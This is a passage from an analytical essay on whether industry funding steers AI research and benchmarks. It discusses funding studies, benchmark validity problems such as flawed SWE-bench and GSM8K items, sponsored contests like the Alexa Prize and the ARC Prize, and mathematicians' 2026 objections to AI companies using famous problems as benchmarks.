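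Industry funding is harder to trace than industry authorship. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched the text of 10,772 papers from three major conferences between 2015 and 2019. The share of papers with both university and company authors rose by 3.6 percentage points a year, while the purely academic share fell by 2.9 points. Between 15 and 20 per cent of the purely academic papers mentioned a company in their acknowledgements. Only three of the 10,772 papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

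The 15 to 20 per cent figure may overstate the share of academics who took money, because a search for company names cannot distinguish a grant from thanks for a useful comment. Authors who did not mention funding were not necessarily hiding anything, since NeurIPS, the largest of these conferences, began to require a funding disclosure only in 2020. Still, readers of these papers had almost no way to learn who had a stake in the results.

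Abdalla and Abdalla examined the public records of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could determine whether 149 of them had received grants or awards from large technology companies, and 77 of those (52 per cent) had. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58 per cent) had received such funding. When former jobs and student funding are also counted, 32 of those 33 had some financial link to the companies.

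The 58 per cent figure has attracted attention because it concerns the people who might be expected to criticise the companies, but the same tables show the same share for professors working on AI of any kind (48 out of 83). These numbers suggest that companies fund AI researchers at famous universities generally, and give no sign that they single out ethicists. Such general funding is less sinister but arguably just as serious for the capture argument.

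### What the papers value

These figures describe who is present. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) tried to find out what researchers were aiming for. They took 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each, and marked every quality that its authors presented as desirable. They identified 59 such values.

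Performance appeared in 96 of the papers, generalisation (success on new data) in 89 and novelty in 77. No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Sixty-eight mentioned no social need that the work might meet, and only one discussed possible harm. Over the decade, the share of papers with ties to the biggest technology companies, through authors or funding, rose from 21 to 66 per cent.

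Birhane and colleagues conclude that researchers define values such as performance in ways that tend to concentrate power. This is persuasive insofar as an accuracy score that improves with more data and bigger machines favours whoever already owns them, but it is harder to accept as evidence about the influence of money. If company ties had changed the field's values, the papers of 2018 and 2019 should differ from those of 2008 and 2009, when the ties were much weaker. Birhane and colleagues leave comparisons between years to later work. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), which automates a similar method and applies it to many more papers, leaves the link with funding to future research.

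Their count is also a problem for Koch and Peterson, who name efficiency among the qualities that the field gave up for accuracy. Efficiency, defined in the count to include economy with data, energy and memory, appeared in 84 of the 100 papers. Perhaps authors praise efficiency in their introductions and then compete on accuracy in their tables, but nobody has shown this for these papers.

### Whether the companies' share shows steering

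Companies hold 91 per cent of the best scores, which is what one would expect whether or not their money steers the tests. They have hired many of the best researchers and bought the most computers, so they would probably hold most of the records even if they had never influenced a test.

The inference is weaker still because academics designed three of the tests on which companies took over the lead. University researchers built ImageNet, the sentiment test in the benchmark count came from Stanford, and one of the count's image tests came from MIT. A professor and two students at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, and Google hired them only after AlexNet had won. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without academic benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might still not have accepted deep learning.

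Company money therefore cannot explain why the field first turned to large neural networks. It may explain why so few people have turned to anything else since, which Koch and Peterson attribute mainly to companies.

Even there, the companies' defenders can answer that the method worked. In 2017 the researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in an award speech, because nobody could explain why it succeeded. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, was furious. He replied that ignoring methods that work better, just because no theory explains them yet, was like looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. LeCun had an obvious interest in the matter, but that does not weaken his argument.

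Some of Hagendorff and Meding's figures support the defenders. Company papers received more citations than academic ones in every year they examined. Companies also took up adversarial methods, which set one system against another, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, about two years before academics did. Both topics later became very popular. Words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "safety" were nearly as common in company papers as in academic ones, differing by about three percentage points. Hagendorff and Meding conclude that industry's positive effect on the field is beyond dispute.

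That claim is too strong, as their own caveat shows. Companies hire academics who are already successful, so company papers might collect more citations even if working for a company added nothing. The word count also has a weakness, because a search for "privacy" would treat different meanings of the word alike. Abdalla and Abdalla describe a workshop organised by Google researchers that dealt mainly with privacy as keeping data safe from attackers, and much less with privacy as a human right.

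Aitken and colleagues compared EMNLP papers that claimed a record score. In relative terms, company papers improved on the previous best by more than twice as much as academic papers, but the absolute improvements were about the same. An improvement from 10 to 20 points doubles a score, while one from 80 to 90 adds only an eighth. Companies therefore probably worked more often on tasks where earlier scores were low, while academics kept to familiar benchmarks where scores were high. Koch and Peterson's argument implies the reverse. However, the sample is small, and a few very large improvements affect the averages.

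Other sciences offer a rough check. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that work using deep learning and AI has grown faster than total scientific output since 2015 in all four broad domains of science, while the use of older statistical methods such as linear regression has stagnated or fallen behind. Technology companies have much less say over what medical or social scientists study, so the spread of deep learning there suggests that researchers find it useful. Koch and Peterson think the monoculture spreads to other sciences because a science that adopts deep learning also takes on its reliance on benchmarks and on models that only companies can afford to build. The growth figures are compatible with both explanations.

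### The reply, and a better comparison

People who believe industry has captured the field's benchmarks have a good reply to the argument that deep learning's success justifies those benchmarks. Deep learning won on accuracy, and they object to the choice of accuracy as the measure, so its high scores can't show that the choice was right. If the field had ranked systems by how well a doctor could check their reasoning, or by how much electricity they used, other methods might have looked more successful.

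Reliance on companies' models can also explain the citations. If 87 in 100 papers need a pretrained model, and companies make nearly all such models, most authors will have to cite a company whether or not they admire its research, so citations would measure dependence as much as quality.

These replies show that the evidence against the capture argument does not refute it, but they do not prove the argument true. Some of its defenders are careful about this. Aitken and colleagues state that their survey does not prove capture. Koch and Peterson, who credit deep learning with extraordinary achievements, say that nobody can answer whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than open-ended research. Whittaker's abstract is much less cautious.

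Aitken and colleagues write that proving capture would require showing that researchers would have asked different questions, or discussed their results differently, without the companies. They suggest comparing periods or subfields that had a lot of industry presence with those that had little. A paper by Klinger and colleagues, discussed in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, makes a start by comparing the range of topics that academics and companies study. Company research covered a narrower range and concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power. This is useful evidence of what companies prefer, but it doesn't show whether their money made academic research narrower or whether companies entered areas that were about to flourish anyway.

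A company's research awards would allow a sharper test. Take professors who only just won an award and others who only just missed it. The two groups should be similar in ability and interests, apart from the money. Then examine the benchmarks that each group went on to build, and count how many score something besides accuracy, such as energy use or the quality of an explanation. Writing *F* for that share among the funded professors and *U* for the share among the unfunded ones:

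$$\text{effect of the money} = (F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose both groups begin at 40 per cent, and five years later the funded professors are at 20 per cent and the unfunded ones at 35. The five-point fall among the unfunded professors shows how much the field was changing anyway, perhaps because accuracy was proving so productive. The funded professors fell by 20 points, so the money accounts for the other 15. If both groups had fallen by 20, the estimated effect would be zero, and the awards would look like a reward for work professors wanted to do anyway.

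Even a result of zero would not settle the argument, because the unfunded professors use the same company models, send their students to the same employers and submit papers to the same reviewers. If capture works through the whole field, as Whittaker believes, it would affect both groups, and subtracting one group's result from the other's would cancel it out. The test can detect only the influence of the grant itself. Detecting wider influence would require subfields that companies entered at different times for reasons unrelated to scientific promise, such as a merger or a change in advertising law, and those will be hard to find. The award comparison is feasible if a company will release the names and rankings of the applicants it rejected.

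## The case that benchmarks mislead whoever pays for them

Some critics doubt that sponsors get what they pay for. If an importer funds a contest on finding bruised apples, programs may get better scores without getting better at finding bruises. People who fear that company money steers research and people who welcome it both usually assume that the sponsor gets the improvement it paid for.

### The blue tray

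Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where a "construct" is something, like intelligence, that nobody can observe directly. Researchers can't observe a program's "reasoning" directly either. They see only its answers, so they need an argument that those answers reveal the ability.

Suppose the importer's inspectors had put 80 per cent of the bruised apples on a blue tray before photographing them, and all the other apples on the bare belt. Nobody tells the organisers, because nobody thinks it matters. Alder's program misses 40 of the 100 bruised apples in the hidden photographs and rejects 10 sound ones, so its accuracy is 97.5 per cent. Then the team adds a rule that anything on a blue tray is bruised. About 32 of the 40 missed apples are on a tray, so the program now misses only 8:

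$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{8 + 10}{2000} = 99.1\%$$

The packing line has no trays, so the program's performance there has not changed. Keeping the test photographs hidden did not help, because they also contain trays.

The same example illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. If the importer had quietly scored a few programs trained on other photographs, none would have learned to use the trays, and the scores would have been a fair guide to which program found bruises best. Once there is a prize, every team keeps whatever raises its score, and relying on the trays takes less work than getting better at finding bruises. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a program trained on the photographs will probably pick up the tray rule without being told to, and its makers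 may never find out.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in medicine. A program that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays was actually recognising chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, the program's performance fell by more than 20 per cent. A hospital that had paid for the original test would have been misled, despite having every reason to want an honest result.

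### A museum of everything

New photographs can solve the blue tray problem once someone notices it, but they would not solve the problem that *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* describes. The paper's title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. He walks through the Carrot Room and other odd collections until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

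The paper's argument starts with the history of the common task method. Researchers developed it for specific jobs such as transcribing speech, where anyone can check whether the test resembles the job. Later they applied it to "visual understanding" and "language understanding", which are not specific jobs. Any dataset comes from particular places and people, and covers only some of what those phrases mean. A high score might still support a broad claim if the tasks came from a theory of what understanding is, but researchers usually chose whatever tasks were convenient.

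The paper's two main cases are ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a well-known set of English tests. GLUE's makers collected 30 suggestions from colleagues and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The nine tasks they kept do not systematically cover the skills needed to understand a language. ImageNet took its categories from an existing database of English words. About 45 per cent of its pictures came from the United States and only about 1 per cent each from China and India. Yet companies have made very broad claims based on such tests. When a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's harder successor in 2021, Microsoft called this an important milestone toward general AI.

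The conclusion seems right, but the museum comparison relies too much on the fact that a test is finite. A poll of a thousand voters can represent millions because the pollster knows who the voters are and can draw them at random. Nobody can list all the tasks that make up language understanding, so nobody can sample them fairly. Hardt's finding that rankings carry over to new datasets doesn't solve this problem, since all the datasets might leave out the same part of language. But the argument is weak against a narrow test, such as one for bruise detection on a single packing line.

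### How common the faults are

The Oxford Internet Institute's review is the largest attempt to count such faults. The reviewers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts read what remained. This left 445 papers introducing a language-model benchmark.

| What the benchmark paper did | Share of 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it tested | 78.2% |
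| Gave evidence that the test measured that ability | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Many of the definitions were contested. The figure for statistics is probably the most damaging, because without such checks a reader cannot tell whether a model is better or scored higher by chance. The other figures need more careful interpretation because they record what researchers wrote in their papers, and a test can be valid even if nobody defended it. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some judgements were evidently difficult.

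The reviewers also took a detailed look at GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021. They judged it generally valid as a test of school arithmetic, but thought that claims about "logical reasoning" needed more support. They noted that models scored significantly lower on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the models had already seen some of the originals.

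Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre collected about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, and sorted the complaints into nine groups, from poor documentation to gaming the tests. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems posted on a programming contest site before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy problems posted later, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier answers. Because the researchers set out to find criticism, their review is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong but cannot show how often it does.

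A more direct check is whether tests of the same ability agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, a model's rank on one reasoning test should predict its rank on another reasoning test better than its rank on a knowledge test, but often it did not. That alone proves little, since models that reason well may also know more, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability could explain many of the scores.

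They also found that, among tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), two benchmarks were more likely to rank models similarly if they shared an answer format, such as multiple choice, than if they shared a subject. A company that pays for a reasoning test may therefore get scores that depend a good deal on how well models handle the test's format.

### One question in twenty

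Some benchmarks also contain plain mistakes. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for them with a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ gets question } j \text{ right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability and *z* is the question's difficulty. If the formula holds, better models should have a better chance of getting each question right. When weaker models do better than stronger ones on a question, the question may be flawed. One GSM8K problem asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The answer is seven dollars, but the scoring program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

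Experts then examined the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. In the worst benchmark, 84 per cent of the 50 had real flaws. That figure measures how well the method finds bad questions, not the share of bad questions in the whole benchmark.

*Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), Stanford HAI's news story about the paper, reports that the researchers searched thousands of benchmarks and found as many as one in twenty invalid. The paper examines only nine benchmarks, and its figure of about 5 per cent, which comes from earlier research, refers to questions within GSM8K, not to whole benchmarks. Even for GSM8K the figure may be too low. In the paper's own experiment, 88 of 997 questions counted as invalid, and an expert found 16 more, which brings the share to just over 10 per cent.

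Errors on that scale matter most when the leading models get nearly everything else right, because their ranking then depends on the flawed questions. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the corrections and second from the top afterward.

### A sponsor's trouble with its own test

OpenAI's experience with programming tests is the best evidence that a sponsor can pay for careful work and still get a flawed benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, an academic benchmark built from real software repairs. Three engineers reviewed each problem, and the company published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

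OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had repeatedly failed. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. One problem's hidden checks required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned. The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 audited problems, although The Decoder reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. The audit therefore identified about 82 bad problems out of the benchmark's 500, or 16 per cent. OpenAI also found that its model and those of Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

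OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI, as a replacement. The top score on its public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. If only 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, at least ten points of the 80.3 per cent score must have come from broken ones.

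OpenAI uses scores like these to advertise its models and to decide whether they are safe to release, so it had a strong reason to want an accurate test. It also had far more money and expertise than most sponsors.

### What practitioners learn from a score

People who use benchmarks at work often seem to know about these problems. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States, eight in research, eight in product development and three in policy. Nearly all trusted scores to show whether one model was better than another, but few thought a score showed whether a model was good enough to use.

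One engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but not for comparing two people. A research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, but a software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. Many interviewees in product or policy work wrote their own tests or had people try the model. Academics relied on public scores much more, and one interviewee said a paper that fails to beat the benchmark will not get published.

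Speech recognition developers were an exception. They were happy with their benchmarks because the word error rate measures almost exactly what they want to improve. This fits the argument about the museum and helps explain why DARPA's speech tests worked so well.

The interviews weaken the claim that benchmarks mislead *whoever* pays for them. A company with its own engineers can use a public score as a first filter and then run better tests, which a small firm or a journalist usually cannot do. But the interviews covered only 19 people, some recruited through social media or one another's recommendations, so they can only illustrate these attitudes. People who volunteer to discuss benchmarks may also be unusually sceptical of them.

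### Whether academic benchmarks are better

If sponsors' interests caused these faults, academic and publicly funded benchmarks should have fewer of them. No published study appears to have tested this. The Oxford Internet Institute's review is poorly suited to answering the question, because it does not cover tests that companies release without formal peer review.

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, come closest. They examined 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39 per cent had code that ran without changes. They detected no effect of company involvement on code quality, but with so few benchmarks they could easily have missed a modest one, and a benchmark with well-written code can still contain bad questions. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) compares 43 groups of benchmarks in company reports with 360 academic benchmark papers.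 It finds that the two sets use different kinds of test, but does not compare their faults.

Individual cases at least show that academics make the same mistakes. University researchers led the work on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and Truong and colleagues found wrong answers and missing information in it. They found the same problems in ThaiExam, a collection of Thai school and professional exams. SWE-bench had unfair hidden checks before OpenAI worked on it. So a benchmark can be bad without company money, although that money might still make a bad one more likely.

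### Which flawed tests survive

People who believe in capture can accept all of this and still argue that money determines which flawed tests become famous. Eriksson and colleagues describe how a benchmark introduced alongside a new model can become a standard simply because the model is popular. OpenAI promoted one programming test, dropped it for another and then disowned that one too. The Decoder suggested that the first change may have been strategic, since leaked answers can make rivals' models look better.

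BBQ, a test of social bias, is a better example. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right choice is "not answerable". A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with reasoning scores than with other bias scores. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. A developer can therefore improve its model's reasoning and report the gain as progress on bias. Nobody has shown that developers chose BBQ for this reason.

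Chu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with prominent authors received more citations, while company involvement had no detectable effect on citations. This is evidence against the idea that company backing makes a benchmark popular among researchers, but citations do not show which scores companies announce.

The history of the programming tests also gives some support to both sides. OpenAI published evidence that its own model had seen the answers, which made its past scores less impressive. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records.

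But OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that its model had failed. Such an audit will find checks that reject correct answers but miss almost all those that accept wrong ones. The later audit of SWE-Bench Pro covered the full set, and in 9.4 per cent of tasks the engineers most often chose overly lenient checks as the main fault. A developer naturally investigates its failures first, so even an honest one will tend to correct errors that lower its score before those that raise it.

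## How sponsors choose the task

Someone has to choose a contest's subject before anyone can write the questions. The fruit importer chose bruises, and DARPA chose spoken questions about warships. If sponsored tests advance research, we would expect companies to pay mostly for problems that researchers already think are important, and solutions to come sooner. If sponsorship steers research, contests should cluster around what sponsors sell, and researchers should drop other problems to enter those contests. If benchmarks mislead sponsors, winning systems should often fail on the sponsors' real problems.

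| Sponsor | Interest | Task | Left out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 1996–97 | Publicity for powerful computers | Beat the world chess champion | Learning, economy with calculation | IBM retired the machine |
| IBM, 2011 | A showcase for software it could sell | Beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Clues with pictures or sound, questions without an agreed answer | A costly failure in medicine |
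| DeepMind, 2013–15 | Proof that one program could learn many tasks | Score points in Atari video games | Learning from little practice | Google bought the company |
| DeepMind, 2016 | Proof of its methods, publicity for Google | Beat a leading professional at Go | Problems without fixed rules | A surge of interest in learning by trial and reward |
| Amazon, from 2016 | A more talkative voice assistant, recruits | Chat with a customer for 20 minutes | Whether customers wanted to chat | Chatbots from outside the contest overtook its entries |
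| Facebook, 2019–20 | Automatic moderation of its sites | Spot videos with faked faces | Who made a video, and whom it harmed | A winner that was wrong on a third of unseen videos |

### Games with a clear winner

In computer chess, IBM took up a challenge that others had set. The mathematician Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer might play, and in 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a world champion. IBM hired the builders of a strong chess machine from Carnegie Mellon University in 1989. It paid for the special chips that let their next machine, Deep Blue, examine some 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

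John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained that competition and commerce had taken precedence over chess as a scientific problem. He compared this to geneticists all breeding fruit flies for racing. A company that sells fast computers, as IBM did, has little reason to want a program that plays well with few calculations. So IBM may have influenced how researchers approached chess, even though it wasn't the reason they began studying it.

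The *Jeopardy!* match also used an existing problem, since NIST had run question-answering contests since 1999. IBM's Watson, which received the clues as text, won easily. IBM then tried to sell Watson to hospitals and spent roughly $4 billion buying companies with health data. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas shelved its Watson project after spending $62 million, and IBM sold much of the health business in 2022. A quiz clue has one agreed answer, while doctors often disagree about the best treatment for a cancer patient. This example supports the concern that benchmarks mislead sponsors, because IBM chose the task, won, and then invested heavily in an ability that the match had not tested.

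DeepMind's Atari work began with a test built by academics at the University of Alberta. In 2015 the company reported that its program had reached at least three-quarters of a human tester's score in 29 of 49 games, after the equivalent of about 38 days of play on each. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. In Go, a foundation set up by the Taiwanese industrialist Ing Chang-ki had offered more than a million dollars for a program that could beat a professional, but the offer expired in 2000 with no winner. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 because it had better methods and far more computing power than earlier programs, not because the prize was bigger.

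In all four cases, the company adopted a task that other people had already set. This fits the view that sponsors speed up work the field values. But the companies chose familiar games with an indisputable score, which make good publicity. Researchers working on problems without that kind of score got no such attention.

*Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) draws on interviews with 12 researchers in universities and companies, held a few months after the Lee Sedol match. Work recruited them through one another's recommendations and warns that they do not represent the field. One compared the popularity of neural networks to "discovering a hammer in your toolbox and then hitting everything with it". That remark is about a method, and the researcher may not have been blaming company money. Work also notes the argument, made by the historian Steven Shapin among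 others, that science has never been free of commercial concerns. The long history of prizes for chess and Go supports this argument.

### Tasks taken from the sponsor's own products

Amazon's Alexa Prize is better evidence of steering. In 2016 Amazon invited university teams to build programs that could chat with owners of its Alexa speakers about popular topics. It gave a dozen teams $100,000 each and cloud computing. The winning team would receive $500,000, and its university another $1 million if the program kept up a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes. The first winner, from the University of Washington, averaged just over ten minutes per conversation and a rating of 3.17 out of 5.

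The contest was valuable to academics, who had studied conversation for decades but could rarely test a program on thousands of members of the public. It also rested on the assumption that people wanted to chat with a loudspeaker at home. A team that thought a good assistant should listen less, or keep no recordings, could not win by building one. The advance Amazon wanted eventually came from elsewhere, in large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Nobody can say what the students would otherwise have studied, but they spent a year or more on Amazon's problem, using Amazon's customers and computers.

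Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge offered $1 million in prizes for software that recognises videos in which someone has used AI to alter a face. To avoid using people's faces without permission, the company paid more than 3,000 actors to appear in the videos. More than 2,000 people took part in the challenge. The best entry was right 82.56 per cent of the time on test videos that resembled the published ones. On a hidden set that included ordinary videos from the internet, the winning entry, by Selim Seferbekov, was right 65.18 per cent of the time.

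Half of the hidden videos were fakes, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. Real fakes are much rarer. Suppose a site receives a million videos, of which 1,000 are fakes, and the winning program is equally accurate on fakes and genuine videos. It would catch about 652 fakes and wrongly flag about 348,000 genuine videos:

$$\frac{652}{652 + 347{,}852} \approx 0.2\%$$

Only about one flag in 500 would be correct, so Facebook could not have used such a program to remove videos automatically. It learned this from its own contest, and the hidden set therefore protected it from being misled about the winner.

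Facebook chose detection as the task for its deepfake contest, which suits a company that has to sort enormous numbers of videos cheaply. The security firm Deeptrace estimated in 2019 that 96 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornographic, and most of the women in them had not consented. For these women, getting a video taken down is more urgent than knowing that it is fake. A contest on finding copies of a reported video, or on handling complaints quickly, might have helped them more.

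### Prizes from people who do not sell the models

XTX Markets, a London trading firm, set up the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize in 2023 with $10 million. Half is for the first publicly shared model that performs at gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Smaller prizes reward progress toward that standard. XTX uses machine learning to forecast prices and hires mathematicians, so it has something to gain, but it doesn't sell the models being tested.

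Its progress contests use newly written problems, so no model can have trained on them. Entries run for a few hours on limited hardware with no internet connection, so a team cannot send the problems to a commercial model. Winners must publish their work. A group called Numina won the first contest in 2024 with 29 correct answers out of 50, and a team from the chip maker NVIDIA won the second in 2025 with 34 on harder problems.

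Companies working outside such rules have been slower to publish their methods. Scientific American reports that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish in a peer-reviewed journal the methods behind AlphaProof, which solved three difficult competition problems in 2024. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard with unreleased models, which could not qualify for XTX's main prize. AI systems now solve research problems, so an olympiad contest is a poor test of the limits of AI, but it can still show what people can do with freely available models and a modest computer.

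The ARC Prize limits cost more strictly. It uses puzzles that François Chollet designed in 2019 while working at Google. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the program has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the prize in 2024 with more than $1 million. Entrants cannot use the internet, and in 2025 each entry could use about $50 of computing. Such a limit would help a team like Cherry, which needed only a fraction of the photographs in the apple contest.

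Teams must also publish their methods before they are paid. In 2024, MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5 per cent, but preferred to keep its method private, so first prize went to a team that scored 53.5 per cent.

A separate ranking without the prize's limits shows how much those limits matter. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the first set of puzzles in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. On a harder second set, the best prize entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent at about 20 cents a puzzle, while a version of Google's Gemini 3 scored 84.6 per cent in February 2026 at a far higher cost. The third set replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover.

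The organisers of the ARC Prize also have interests. In 2025 Chollet and Knoop founded Ndea, an AI company that pursues an alternative to relying on large language models alone, and puzzles that language models fail to solve support its case for that approach. The teams also depend on large companies. Numina adapted a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and NVIDIA employees won both the 2025 ARC contest and XTX's second contest with models from Alibaba. Independent funders can reward openness and low cost, which commercial leaderboards mostly do not, but their contests still depend on companies giving away models for entrants to build on.

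### Which tests developers report

A developer can also choose among existing tasks by deciding which benchmark scores to announce. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack and colleagues identified the abilities that the 231 benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025 were meant to measure.

Of the fifteen most popular benchmarks, Baack and colleagues list ten that include mathematics, six that test reasoning and knowledge across subjects, and three that test programming. They say that 41.7 per cent of the benchmarks test mathematics, but the correct figure from their list is 67 per cent. They divided by the 24 labels instead of the fifteen benchmarks, some of which have more than one label. One of the ten is doubtful, since GPQA Diamond consists of questions in chemistry, physics and biology. Four others contain only competition mathematics.

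The most popular test, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8 per cent of the announcements analysed. AIME is an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. No AI company paid for it, and few customers need help with problems like these. Developers probably favour it because it is hard, new every year and very easy to mark. Their choice still steers what the field measures somewhat, but more toward what is convenient to test than toward any product.

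The newer tests look more commercial. All twelve of the highlighted benchmarks that measured strategic planning came out in 2025, as developers were starting to sell "agents" that carry out long tasks. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the tests they used on their own models, and more than half of those dated from 2025.

| Affiliation of benchmark authors | All highlighted benchmarks | Those published in 2025 |
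|---|---|---|
| Industry, all developers' choices | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Academia, all developers' choices | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| Industry, Western developers' choices | 52.3% | 64.5% |
| Academia, Western developers' choices | 38.2% | 27.9% |

These figures cover a single year, so the difference between the columns is only weak evidence of a trend. Companies may simply announce new tests sooner than universities do. One researcher assigned abilities to the benchmarks, although the others reviewed the choices. The announcements also omit results that developers put in technical documents, where most safety scores appear, and none of the 231 benchmarks tested safety or bias.

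Developers also described the same task in different ways. LiveCodeBench's makers present it as a programming test, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that used it did the same. Others called it a test of reasoning or of "cost-efficient intelligence". GPQA Diamond's makers wanted hard questions for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but developers mostly use it to advertise how much their models know.

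### The mathematicians' objection

In September 2026 mathematicians objected publicly to AI companies' use of their problems. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of liquids and gases. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered Millennium Prizes of $1 million each. The next day, current and former mathematicians at Caltech published an open letter against the Mathathon, a student contest there that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to sponsor.

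McKay (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech 'Mathathon'* that 100 teams were to show how AI tools could responsibly increase human understanding of mathematics. In the first round, each team would have 40 hours and $20,000 worth of AI use to work on an unsolved problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造"垃圾数学"* (2026). The sponsoring companies, including OpenAI, were to supply the full $2 million in AI use. A contest built around such a gift is unlikely to reward a team that shows where mathematicians would do better without AI. Critics feared in a letter that the companies would take credit for the work of talented undergraduates. OpenAI withdrew on 10 September, acknowledging that AI's rapid progress was disruptive for mathematics.

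On 11 September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many areas, but they object to companies using these problems as a benchmark, which they call "detrimental to the science of mathematics". They argue, roughly, that famous problems used to be good landmarks because nobody could solve one without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies, they say, announce solutions in a rush, often without a proper account of the methods or of earlier work, so a solved problem is no longer a sure sign that anyone understands more.

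This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole discipline. It fits poorly with the argument that company money makes researchers study tasks they would not have chosen, because mathematicians chose these problems themselves and offered million-dollar prizes for some of them. The complaint is about the effects of companies taking up the problems that mathematicians valued most.

The statement had more than 7,200 signatories within five days. Howlett points out in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before. In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had already called for action on AI in mathematical research. The Next Web quotes its warning that technology companies have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate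 what their products can do.

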